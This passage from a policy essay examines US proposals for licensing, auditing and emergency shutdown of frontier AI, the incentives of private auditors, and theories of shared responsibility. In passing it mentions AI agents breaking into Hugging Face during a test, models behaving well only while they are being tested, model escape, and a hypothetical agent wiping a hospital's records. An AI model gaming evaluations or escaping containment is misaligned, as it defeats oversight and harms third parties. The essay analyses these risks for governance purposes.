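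SAFE would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before they are used, even internally. CAISI could limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require people to keep meaningful control of AI research, which would in effect let it ban fully automated research. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months, though the power to halt a model in an emergency would start almost immediately. At the current pace, developers could release several generations of models before the main rules applied.

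The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would place testing in the Department of Energy. Developers would have to take part in the testing before deploying a covered model, or pay at least $1 million a day. They would not have to pass, so a company could deploy a model that did badly. The sponsors wrote to congressional leaders in September that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

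The definitions in a separate House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, leave out the event that prompted it. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. But the bill covers systems that a company offers to others, and incidents outside structured testing. The breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) points out.

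Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which would give the final decision to a judge. The Commerce Department could ask the federal district court in Washington to halt a model, and no other federal agency could suspend one. The judge could order a halt only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that none of the incidents AI companies have disclosed caused harm on that scale. A court may therefore have to rely on a forecast of harm, which the company's lawyers will dispute.

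The drafts also differ on how far federal law should override state law. Obernolte and Trahan's first draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call (2026). The July bill would still have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in several areas, including outside audits. Trahan's revision makes federal law a minimum that states may exceed, while Anthropic's draft would override some state laws. Developers prefer one set of rules to fifty, but a weak federal law that replaced stronger state laws could leave the public less protected than it is now.

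Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They would need four more senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require, or 11 more senators and about 31 more House members to override a veto by President Trump. In September Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX". Some Republicans are more open to a law. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee until January, told the Associated Press that he hoped for common ground on catastrophic risk. But in early December lawmakers had not agreed on the main provisions of a final bill or on whether it should override state law, according to AP.

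### What an approval establishes

The MONITOR Act would make a model's release depend on approval, so its value depends on how often the tests are wrong. Suppose that 100 models apply for approval and that 5 of them are dangerous. The test catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. On average, the results would be:

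| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4 | 9.5 | 13.5 |
| Passed | 1 | 85.5 | 86.5 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

Before the test, any one model has a 5% chance of being dangerous. For a model that passes, the chance is about 1.2% (1 in 86.5). This reduction of roughly three-quarters is valuable, but passing does not show that any particular model is safe.

A refusal is even less conclusive. Only 4 of the 13.5 flagged models are dangerous, so about 70% of them are safe. The regulator could give flagged models a second, independent test of the same quality and approve those that pass. On average, this would approve 8.55 of the 9.5 safe models, but also 0.8 of the 4 dangerous ones that the first test had caught.

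The chance that an approved model is dangerous also depends on how common dangerous models are among those submitted. If *d* is the share of submitted models that are dangerous, *s* the share of dangerous models that the test catches and *f* the share of safe models that it wrongly flags, that chance is *d*(1 − *s*) / [*d*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *d*)(1 − *f*)]. If 20 of the 100 models were dangerous instead of 5, a model approved by the same test would have a 5.3% chance of being dangerous. As models become more capable, the share that are dangerous could rise, and approval would then be weaker evidence of safety even if the test had not changed.

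The test may also become less effective if more models recognise it and behave well during it. If it caught only 40% of dangerous models instead of 80%, an approved model in the original example would have a 3.4% chance of being dangerous, almost three times as high as before. The regulator might mistake the drop in flagged models for progress.

Whether to require approval depends on how much harm each kind of error does, as well as how often it occurs. In the example, the rule blocks four dangerous models and delays 9.5 safe ones. If each delay costs society $100 million, the rule is worth having only if blocking a dangerous model prevents more than about $240 million in harm on average. A model that could help start an epidemic might do far more harm than that, but one that gives bad tax advice probably would not.

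### The arguments over licensing

The best argument for licensing is that governments can't undo some harms. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall every copy, and a court can't reverse an epidemic by fining the company that helped cause it. The damage could also exceed everything the company owns. Liability gives a developer too little reason for care if the worst outcome would bankrupt it several times over. (Whether an official approval would weaken liability further is a separate question.)

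Licensing would also help a developer that wants to be careful. If its rivals need approval too, it loses fewer customers by delaying a release for more tests. A developer that must persuade an examiner before it can sell its model also has a strong reason to supply good evidence, including evidence it might not otherwise have produced. OpenAI itself called for licensing of powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

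Some proposals would license companies as well as models. A framework from Representative Pramila Jayapal would require AI companies to hold public charters, modeled on those of national banks, and to renew them every ten years. High-risk systems would also need approval before release, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make a narrower case for focusing on companies in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. They argue that a system's risks increasingly depend on the software around a model and the computing power used to run it, so rules tied to a model's characteristics quickly go out of date. An approval has the same weakness, since it covers a model only as the examiners saw it, whereas a company's security and management change more slowly.

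One objection to licensing is delay. Open models have recently trailed the best closed ones on cyber tasks by four to seven months. If approval took eight months, attackers could download a foreign model of similar skill while American hospitals were still waiting for permission to use a defensive tool. A legal deadline would help, but legislators would also have to decide what happens when the regulator misses it. Automatic approval would let dangerous models through if the regulator were understaffed, but if the model stayed blocked, officials could stop its release by doing nothing. Requiring approval only for large jumps in capability would reduce the number of cases, though someone would still have to decide which updates count.

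Licensing could also entrench the largest companies. A $20 million application would be a small expense for a developer that spends billions, but it could keep out a new one, which makes OpenAI's early support for licensing look more self-interested. Supporters can answer that the rules need not apply to small companies. The FRONTIER Act ties its heavier duties to spending on AI development so that smaller firms avoid them, according to Rep. Obernolte's office. This is a good answer for most startups, which don't train frontier models, but a weaker one for a company about to cross the threshold. It also doesn't fit Jayapal's framework, which would require even smaller AI companies to hold a charter.

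There is more evidence for the fear of political misuse after 2026. A president who dislikes a company could have its application refused, or approve it in return for a favor. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who thinks such a president could most easily abuse emergency shutdown powers and broad powers to make rules. Bullock thinks this risk could justify the weaker powers in Anthropic's draft bill, even for someone who takes safety seriously. Thezvi suspects that Anthropic worries more about enforcement against itself than about the government's ability to enforce rules against everyone.

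The danger exists even without a licensing law. The administration restricted Mythos and Fable without one, and a future president could do the same. A law that required published standards, written reasons and a judge's approval within days would constrain a hostile president more than the present arrangement does, provided it also prevented the president from using export controls to get around it. The constraint would be weaker if judges routinely deferred to secret claims about national security.

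The hardest objection to answer is that a license might give false assurance. Tests of frontier models are still unreliable, so hospitals and banks might trust a licensed model more than the evidence justifies. Officials could reduce this risk by stating what they tested, under what conditions and for how long the result holds. But customers tend to remember that a product has approval and forget the conditions, which companies are unlikely to mention in their advertising.

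Poor tests are a bigger problem for routine approval than for an emergency stop. Approval requires evidence that a model is safe, and tests that miss dangers provide little of it, whereas a single well-documented attack may be enough evidence of danger to justify a stop. An emergency stop is easier to misuse, though, because officials can order it quickly and on thin evidence. A legislature that trusted neither the tests nor the president could begin by giving officials firm powers to demand information and order corrections, and by letting them order emergency stops that a judge must confirm within days.

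## Private auditors under public supervision

Few governments have the staff to examine every AI developer, so several laws and bills assign this work to private auditors supervised by a public body. In the full version of this arrangement, the state licenses or registers the auditors, and every large developer has to use one. The auditor checks the company's conduct against a standard or the company's own promises. An audit is broader than an evaluation because the auditor may test the model but also reads internal records and interviews staff, for example to learn whether the company ran the tests it told the public about.

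No American state yet has a full system of private auditing under public supervision. Illinois will require audits but does not license auditors, while California will register auditors but does not require frontier developers to hire one.

### Illinois and California

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, uses the same thresholds as California's SB 53. New York also has a law on frontier developers, but of the three states, only Illinois requires an independent audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Large developers must hire an auditor every year from January 2028 or from 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later.

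The developer chooses the auditor and pays it. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor may see everything it reasonably needs, including the unredacted versions of documents that the developer published with redactions. To protect its secrets, the developer can require the auditor to read the material at the developer's premises and can restrict copying and note-taking.

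The auditor then writes a report on whether the developer substantially complied with the Act, where it fell short and why, and whether the managers responsible for safety have enough power to do their job. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send that copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. If officials ask to see the report itself, the developer can still redact it to protect trade secrets or security. The developer must describe and justify what it removes, but the state will normally see only the redacted version.

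An unfavorable audit report has no automatic consequence. The attorney general can sue a developer that skips the audit, breaks its own safety framework or misleads the public. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The audit rule covers only companies with revenue above $500 million, so a first penalty would be less than 0.2% of a company's annual revenue. The published report might worry such a company more than the penalty, if its customers and insurers read it.

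The audit is also limited to whether the developer wrote a framework, followed it and made the required disclosures. As in California, the developer decides what the framework promises, so a company that promised little could pass its audit and release a dangerous model. Still, outsiders can read the published promises themselves but cannot see whether the company keeps them, so the audit covers what they most need help with.

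California's governor approved two laws on auditors on 9 September 2026. *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) requires the state to open a registry of AI auditors by January 2029. After that, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the controls that a company needs to comply with California law. To register, auditors pay a fee and supply details of their business, certifications and methods, but officials do not test their competence.

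AB 1405 does set rules on independence. Registered auditors can't audit a system they helped to build, or assign an audit to someone who held a relevant job at the company in the past 12 months. People can't look for work at a company while they are auditing it. An earlier version of the bill would also have stopped them from taking a job there for 12 months afterwards. The final law dropped that rule, so a company can still reward a lenient auditor with a job.

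The auditor gives its report to the company, and AB 1405 does not require either of them to send it to the state. The report must disclose any important gaps in what the auditor could see, which should at least make it harder to pass off a shallow audit as a thorough one. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct to the state, which can remove the auditor from the registry after giving it a chance to correct the problem.

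The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports the state's estimate that running an earlier version of the registry would cost $5–10 million a year. If 50 auditors split $5 million equally, each would pay $100,000 a year. A large accounting firm could easily afford that, but a small nonprofit that specializes in frontier models might find it hard to pay.

California's other law, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates a status closer to a license. By January 2028 the state must publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in AI risk. It must also explain how it will withdraw the status, for example over conflicts of interest or poor security. Each organization will report every year on its methods and any changes in its funding, but not on what it found at particular companies. The law expressly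 leaves developers free not to hire one. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), earlier versions of the bill would have set up a state commission on AI safety and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits, but legislators removed both provisions.

The two states' laws may work better together than either does alone. A developer that needs an audit for Illinois could choose an organization that California has designated, which would make the result more credible. But it would not have to, and a developer that expected a bad result would have a reason to choose a different organization.

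### The White House accord and the December deadline

Congress has considered requiring audits and licensing auditors in the same law. Transformer reports that the draft Great American AI Act would require frontier developers to have an auditor licensed by CAISI, but would not make them follow the auditor's recommendations. Two of the later bills, FRONTIER and MONITOR, also rely on private verifiers, according to Hashim and colleagues. A bad report could matter much more under MONITOR than in Illinois, because a developer would need the regulator's approval to release a model.

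For now, federal policy on auditors rests on the one-page accord that Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its main terms. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, and to have both an internal team and "an independent external auditor or evaluator" check that the monitoring works. A committee of independent directors will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

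The committee is the most useful part of this arrangement, because managers can easily ignore criticism from an auditor that reports only to them. But none of the four commitments involves publishing an auditor's report or sending it to the government. The accord also leaves each company to find its own auditor and, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, does not prescribe a testing method. The companies will instead meet regularly to agree on standards.

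On 4 October the president announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy, with a report due in 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). By early December the Force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues reported. The companies' promise now has a deadline, but it is still unclear what makes an auditor independent or what happens to a company that misses the date. The accord itself contains no penalty. A developer in a hurry may also hire whoever is available, such as an accounting firm that knows little about models or an evaluator that already depends on the developer for work.

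| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 and SB 813 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer use an auditor? | Yes, every year from 2028 | No | Only because it promised to |
| Who chooses? | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Who pays? | Developer, with a fee that can't depend on the result | Developer, with the same rule for designated organizations | Not specified |
| What may the auditor see? | Whatever it reasonably needs | Whatever the developer provides, though the auditor must disclose gaps | Not specified |
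| Who receives the report? | Developer, which publishes a redacted copy and sends it to the state | Developer | Committee of the developer's board |
| What follows a bad report? | The attorney general may sue over the violation | Nothing automatic | The committee should see that the company fixes the problem |

The US policy director of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that works on standards for such audits, told AP that the institute wants them to be compulsory for every frontier developer. AVERI's founder, Miles Brundage, led the work on *Frontier AI Auditing*, which proposes four "AI Assurance Levels". These range from an audit of limited length and access to continuous checking that could detect a developer's attempts to deceive the auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends the lowest level as a minimum for frontier developers now, and the second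 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. The upper two levels would need methods that do not exist yet.

Audits would be easier to compare if each one stated its level of scrutiny. At present, "independently audited" could mean a week of reading documents or a year inside the company, and a customer can't tell which. A licensing body could require a particular level and raise it as methods improve.

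### Evaluators inside the companies

The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 come closer to continuous checking than any of these laws does. A yearly auditor arrives after most of the important decisions and has to know which records to ask for. An embedded evaluator can follow a model through training and hear engineers' doubts while there is still time to act on them. The evaluator may also learn of failed tests that the company never wrote up.

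Anthropic's arrangement with METR seems stronger than OpenAI's because OpenAI's four evaluators apparently get less access. But both companies chose their evaluators, and no law would stop either company from ending its arrangement after an unwelcome report.

Working inside a company can also make evaluators sympathetic to it. American bank regulators have long stationed examiners inside the largest banks. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to review its supervision. His 2009 report found that its examiners deferred too much to the banks. Those examiners were public employees whom the banks had not chosen, so evaluators who are there at a company's invitation may face greater pressure. Rotating the evaluators would help, but each new team would need time to learn how the company works.

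### An experiment with pollution auditors

Illinois, California and the accord all let the developer choose its own auditor. The best direct evidence on whether this matters comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where factories that could pollute heavily had to submit a yearly report from a private auditor they chose and paid.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement. They took 473 plants around two cities, Ahmedabad and Surat, and for two years left about half of them under the old rules. For the rest they changed three things:

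1. The regulator's scheme assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could not pick a lenient one.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, so the plant could not reward or punish it.
3. Independent technicians returned to a random sample of plants and repeated some of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

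Under the old rules, the auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the researchers' own measurements put the figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit, as would be expected if they had been invented to show compliance.

Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters. Some auditing firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more honestly under the new ones. The old system had therefore given ordinary auditors a reason to lie, and replacing the dishonest ones would not have been enough.

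The experiment introduced random assignment, central payment and repeated measurements together, so it can't show how much each contributed to the improvement. A state that adopted only one of them might see much less benefit. The regulator could also punish plants severely, even by closing them, so plants had a reason to clean up once the reports became accurate. An accurate report on a frontier model might have less effect if nobody could act on it.

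AI audits differ from pollution audits in ways that could make the problem smaller or larger. The public paid little attention to any one report on a Gujarat factory, whereas journalists and rival testers would scrutinize an audit of OpenAI, and an auditor caught in a false report could lose its reputation. But credit-rating agencies had valuable reputations before 2008 and still gave top ratings to mortgage securities whose issuers paid them. Leniency is also harder to prove in an AI audit, because two honest auditors may reach different conclusions about a model, while technicians could repeat a chimney reading in an afternoon.

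### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX shows what can happen when a regulator goes further and relies on the company's own employees. Two of the aircraft crashed, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the design, but Boeing employees did much of the work on its behalf. The law lets the agency delegate tasks to a unit within a manufacturer. The unit's members stay on the manufacturer's payroll while they check the company's compliance for the government.

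Several official investigations found that this arrangement had failed. A panel of aviation authorities from the United States and other countries concluded in 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it independently. The Transportation Department's inspector general reached a similar conclusion. During development, Boeing had increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail in a single activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. FAA engineers did not fully understand the system until after the first crash.

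In its final report of September 2020, the House transportation committee cited an internal Boeing survey from 2016 in which 39% of responding employees with delegated duties said they had experienced undue pressure. The committee also found that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had needed more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, a delay he judged catastrophic. Some employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew of the result, but nobody told the agency.

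Delegation still has serious defenders. The FAA's acting head told senators in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. An expert committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary reported in January 2020 that the system was effective and that the FAA should keep it, with improvements. American airlines also had a remarkably good safety record for years under delegation. A fully staffed FAA might still have missed the fault behind the crashes, though it would have had a better chance of hearing about the simulator test.

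Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now individually approve the manufacturers' employees who act for it and give them advisers within the agency. The Act prohibits managers from interfering with these employees' work and requires manufacturers to disclose critical safety information. The FAA also can't delegate decisions about some new and critical features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

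These reforms reduced the pressure but did not end it. An expert panel created by the Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganized its unit so that managers had fewer chances to retaliate against the unit's members. But Boeing still set the members' pay and decided who would be laid off, so some chances to retaliate remained.

An outside auditor would be under less pressure from an AI developer than Boeing's employees were from Boeing, since the developer could not cut the auditor's salary or block a promotion. But the developer could still alter a model after the audit, as Boeing altered MCAS after its early safety analysis, and the supervising agency would not know the audit was out of date unless somebody had to report the change. The FAA's experience also suggests that an agency cannot supervise work it does not understand, so a state that hires private auditors would still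 need its own experts to judge the audits.

### Lenient auditors and some remedies

Private auditors have advantages over government testers. They can pay market salaries and start work without waiting for a budget. One firm can use the same examination to satisfy Illinois, a European regulator and an insurer, whereas three governments might each want their own examination. Several auditors with different methods may find more faults than a single institute. Although a developer can dismiss a private auditor, the White House can't tell one to stop publishing as easily as it told CAISI.

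The main objection is that developers will look for an auditor who is easy to satisfy. Even honest disagreement among auditors would help developers. Suppose that a model has a serious fault and that each qualified auditor has an 80% chance of finding it. A developer that uses one auditor has a 20% chance of a clean report. If it could quietly commission three reports and publish the best, the chance of getting at least one clean report would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. With five reports, it would be about 67%. These figures assume that the auditors' mistakes are independent. They are too high if auditors all tend to miss the same faults, and too low if developers already know which auditors are lenient.

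Financial auditing has rules against this. When an American public company changes its auditor, it must tell investors within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements over its accounts. After the Enron scandal, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required independent directors, not managers, to hire the auditor, and set up a public board to inspect auditing firms. In its 2024 inspections, the board found that auditors lacked enough evidence for their opinion in 39% of the audits it reviewed, down from 46% a year earlier. The board picks many of the riskier audits, so the rate across all audits is probably lower. Still, more than twenty years of supervision have not made auditors reliably careful, though without inspections these failures might have stayed hidden.

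The Illinois Act has no comparable rule about changing auditors, so a developer can hire a different one each year without explaining why. A simple fix would be to require developers to disclose every auditor they engage and every report they receive, including drafts. The state could also require auditors to send their full reports to the attorney general at the same time as to the company, under a duty of confidentiality. The state would then see the full findings, including any the developer chose not to publish.

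Central payment would be fairly easy to add too. Illinois already charges large developers for their share of the cost of running the Act, so it could collect auditors' fees in the same way. Random assignment is harder because few organizations can audit a frontier developer well, and several of them already work for one. If only four auditors were qualified and two had conflicts of interest, the state would have just two to draw from. It could instead let the developer reject one or two names from a short list, or assign an auditor for three years so that the developer gains nothing by complaining about it after the first year.

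Repeating part of the work may be the most valuable remedy, because it doesn't need a large pool of auditors. CAISI or a state's own experts could rerun some tests on a stored copy of the model and reread a sample of the records. The penalty for a false report would have to be large. If an auditor expected leniency to bring it $2 million in future business, and officials rechecked one audit in five and always spotted a false one, the penalty would have to exceed $10 million to make leniency unprofitable. Few states would fine a small nonprofit that much. Removal from California's registry might cost a larger auditor as much, because it would lose its clients for all audits under the state's AI laws, not only the developer it had favored.

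## What it means to share responsibility

If an auditor and a public institute have examined a model that later causes harm, its developer may say that all three share the responsibility. That could mean that each helped cause the harm, failed to do its job, deserves blame, must explain itself or must pay compensation. These claims are largely independent, so the developer could be right about one and wrong about the others.

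### One accident, five kinds of responsibility

Suppose a developer is testing an AI agent's hacking skills on a network that should be cut off from the internet. A technician, working from an out-of-date diagram, leaves one connection open. The developer's head of security had agreed to inspect the network before every test, but she skips this inspection to catch a flight. The agent reaches the internet through that connection and wipes a hospital's records.

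The open connection, the skipped inspection, the agent's behavior and the hospital's lack of backups are all causally responsible for the damage. This kind of responsibility doesn't require wrongdoing, or even a person, since a short circuit can be causally responsible for a fire.

The head of security had task responsibility for the inspection, and would have had it even if nothing had gone wrong. She also deserves blame, which depends on what people knew and could have done as well as on what they caused. The technician's mistake contributed as much to the accident as hers did, but he may deserve no blame if he had no reason to doubt the diagram.

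Accountability may fall on yet another person. A regulator could summon the company's chief executive to explain the accident, even if he had never heard of the inspection. Liability would probably fall on the company, so its shareholders would bear the cost even though they did nothing wrong. The law sometimes makes one party pay for another's fault, as when parents are liable for what their young children do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* describes this "vicarious" liability as conflicting with the ideal that people should suffer only for their own faults.

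People often confuse responsibility with liability, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*. In this example, the company could pay the hospital a generous settlement without anyone learning that the head of security had skipped the inspection, and she might skip the next one too.

### Answering to someone

The word "accountability" is also a problem because people use it for almost anything they like in a government. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), compared the concept to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrower meaning. He defined accountability as a relationship between an actor, which can be a person or an organization, and a forum, which can be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a superior or even a journalist. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum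 can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

Bovens argues that accountability requires possible consequences, because without them the actor is only providing information. Some scholars disagree and think that explaining and debating are enough. For Bovens, the consequences can be legal penalties, but they can also be a minister's forced resignation or an official's loss of reputation on television. They only have to be possible, since the forum that hears the actor's explanation may approve of it.

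On this definition, transparency helps accountability but is not the same thing. Posting a safety framework online doesn't make a developer answer questions about it. Consulting people before a decision isn't accountability either, because it lets them influence the decision but doesn't make anyone justify it afterwards.

The consequences can also come from someone other than the forum. Bovens gives the example of audit offices, which can expose waste but usually cannot stop it. A parliament reads the findings and puts pressure on a minister, who puts pressure on the agency. A testing institute with no power over developers can play a similar role if it is free to publish its assessments. CAISI has not had that freedom since June 2026.

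Bovens allows for obligations that actors impose on themselves, such as voluntary audits. The White House accord of September 2026 could therefore create some accountability inside each company, if the directors who receive an auditor's report are willing to question and punish managers. But a company can drop an obligation it gave itself more easily than one imposed by others.

### Many hands

A forum needs to know whom to question, which may be unclear after a large organization fails. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for the result.

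After a failure, people usually blame either the person at the top or the organization as a whole. Thompson argued that both responses distort the idea of responsibility, and he returned to them in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014). A leader who "takes responsibility" for a failure rarely suffers much, at least in politics, and the announcement often ends the search for the people whose decisions led to the failure.

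Blaming only the organization wrongly treats its members as all equally guilty or all excused, whatever each of them did. It also hurts innocent members, because punishing an organization partly punishes the people in it. Thompson accepted that organizations should sometimes face fines or other sanctions, but he objected to leaving individuals out.

Thompson's main example is the commission that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001. It deliberately avoided blaming individuals, and one of its chairs later explained that a list of "bad actors" would have broken up the commission. Its report instead found a "failure of imagination" and described information that agencies had not shared, without identifying who should have shared it. Thompson points out that this left reformers unable to tell which jobs needed redesigning. The commissioners may still have been right about the politics,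 since they could not have achieved any reform if the commission had broken up.

Thompson preferred to look for personal responsibility. He held officials responsible for an outcome if their acts or omissions helped to cause it and they did not act under compulsion or in ignorance. He argued that investigators who apply this test carefully will find more people responsible than critics expect. For example, it may be impossible to name one person who caused all the damage from the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, but it is easier to find out who failed to take the usual precautions when drilling the well.

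Ignorance is also a weaker excuse than it seems. Competent executives know that crews sometimes skip steps, and they should plan for it even if they can't predict which crew will skip which step. The same goes for the head of security's manager, who could have arranged for someone else to inspect the network while she was away.

Computing adds further difficulties. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum identified four barriers to accountability in 1996, and she and her co-authors later reconsidered them for systems that learn from data (Cooper, Laufer et al., 2022). One is the problem of many hands. The other three are that developers can dismiss faults as "bugs" that no software can avoid, people can blame the computer itself, and companies can own software without accepting liability for it.

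One of Nissenbaum's cases was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that between 1985 and 1987 gave massive overdoses to six patients, some of whom died. Each group involved could blame another, since programmers had written faulty software, the manufacturer had relied on that software in place of physical safety devices, and hospital staff had kept treating patients despite frequent error messages.

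All four barriers exist in frontier AI. The fact that no filter stops every attack doesn't excuse a developer for leaving open a gap that a tester reported a month earlier. The sentence "OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face" is accurate, but it leaves out the people who designed the test, gave the agents their tools and were responsible for containing them. Talk of "rogue" agents makes it easier to leave these people out.

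### Whether responsibility is a fixed quantity

Thompson concedes that even after investigators using his approach have blamed everyone who deserves it, the harm may exceed the sum of what those people did. This treats responsibility as something that can be added up. Everyday language often does the same, as when people "divide" responsibility, "shift" it or take their "share". The word "dilution" suggests that the amount is fixed, so that a developer must have less once an overseer has some.

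In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) argued against a similar way of counting, applied to the good and harm that people do rather than to blame. According to what he called the share-of-the-total view, people who produce a result together each produce a fraction of it.

In one of his examples, floodwater has trapped a hundred miners, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that will save them. Five people are available, and one of them could instead save ten other people by going elsewhere alone. On the view, if all five stand on the platform, each of them saves 20 lives. Since 20 is more than ten, the view implies that the fifth person should join the others, so the ten people die even though the other four could have saved the miners without that person.

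Parfit then supposes that only four people are available and that all four are needed to save the hundred. One of them could instead save 50 people elsewhere. On this view, his share of saving the hundred is only 25 lives, so he should save the 50, even though the hundred will then die.

Parfit solves this by comparing what happens if a person acts with what happens if they don't. Each of the four necessary rescuers then counts as saving all hundred lives, with the help of the others. The four credits add up to 400, but this is not a contradiction because they aren't shares of a single total. The same reasoning applies to safety checks. Suppose a developer and an auditor both neglect a test that would have revealed a fault, and the fault injures 100 people. If either had run the test and acted on it, nobody would have been hurt, so each could have prevented all 100 injuries.

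Comparing outcomes in this way creates a puzzle when either of two acts alone would have caused the harm. If two people shoot a man at the same moment and each bullet would have killed him, neither shooter made any difference. Parfit answers that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. The philosopher Ben Eggleston objected that this makes mere participation matter, although Parfit had given the unneeded fifth rescuer no credit for participating. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) offers a reading of Parfit meant to avoid the inconsistency.

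In his 1985 essay "Sharing Responsibility", Michael Zimmerman argued that talk of sharing responsibility misleads people into imagining a pie, with smaller slices for everyone as more people share it. If a gunman deliberately kills someone, adding a second gunman whose bullet strikes at the same instant doesn't change what the first did, why he did it, or how deadly his bullet was. It's hard to see why he should be less responsible. Both can be fully responsible for the death, though neither is solely responsible.

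The case is harder if the victim would have survived a single bullet. Some philosophers think each gunman is then less responsible, because his shot only contributed to the death. Zimmerman replied that every shot depends on other conditions to kill, such as the absence of a bulletproof vest. Even if his critics are right, the first gunman is less responsible because a second bullet was needed, not because the second gunman was guilty. The first gunman's contribution would have been just as partial if the second gun had fallen off a shelf and fired by accident.

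Some formal measures make responsibility fall as more people take part. Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed in 2004 that a person's degree of responsibility for an outcome is 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that person. In a 5–4 vote, each of the five winners is decisive, so *N* is 0 and each has a responsibility of 1. In a 9–0 vote, four others would have to switch sides first, so each of the nine has a responsibility of 1/5. Followers of Zimmerman would say that this repeats the mistake of treating responsibility as a pie to be divided. But the measure does not divide a fixed total, since the individual figures add up to 5 in the close vote and 1.8 in the unanimous one.

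These arguments show that adding an overseer does not necessarily reduce the developer's blame. A developer that knowingly releases a dangerous model is no less to blame because an inspector also failed to stop it. An overseer can still affect the developer's blame in other ways. Suppose a public institute uses classified information to assure a developer that a certain capability is harmless. If the developer had good reason to trust the institute and nothing to suggest otherwise, it is less to blame for any harm that follows, because its belief was reasonable. It would be equally excused if it had relied on an equally reliable textbook.

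The idea of a fixed quantity does suit compensation. If an accident costs a hospital $10 million, the hospital should normally recover no more than that for the loss, so whatever the auditor pays reduces what the developer owes. Even so, some legal systems make each of several wrongdoers liable to the victim for the whole sum. The victim can collect it only once, but from any of them, and whoever pays can then try to recover part of it from the others.

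We also can't infer from the philosophical arguments how people will behave. An engineer who knows that an institute will test the model after her may feel less responsible and test less carefully, even though the arguments show that this is a mistake.

### A panel that releases a model most of its members oppose

Sometimes it is hard to find even one person to blame. Suppose a three-member public panel may release a model only if its dangerous capabilities are low and its safeguards hold. The members vote separately on each condition, and the two results determine the panel's decision.

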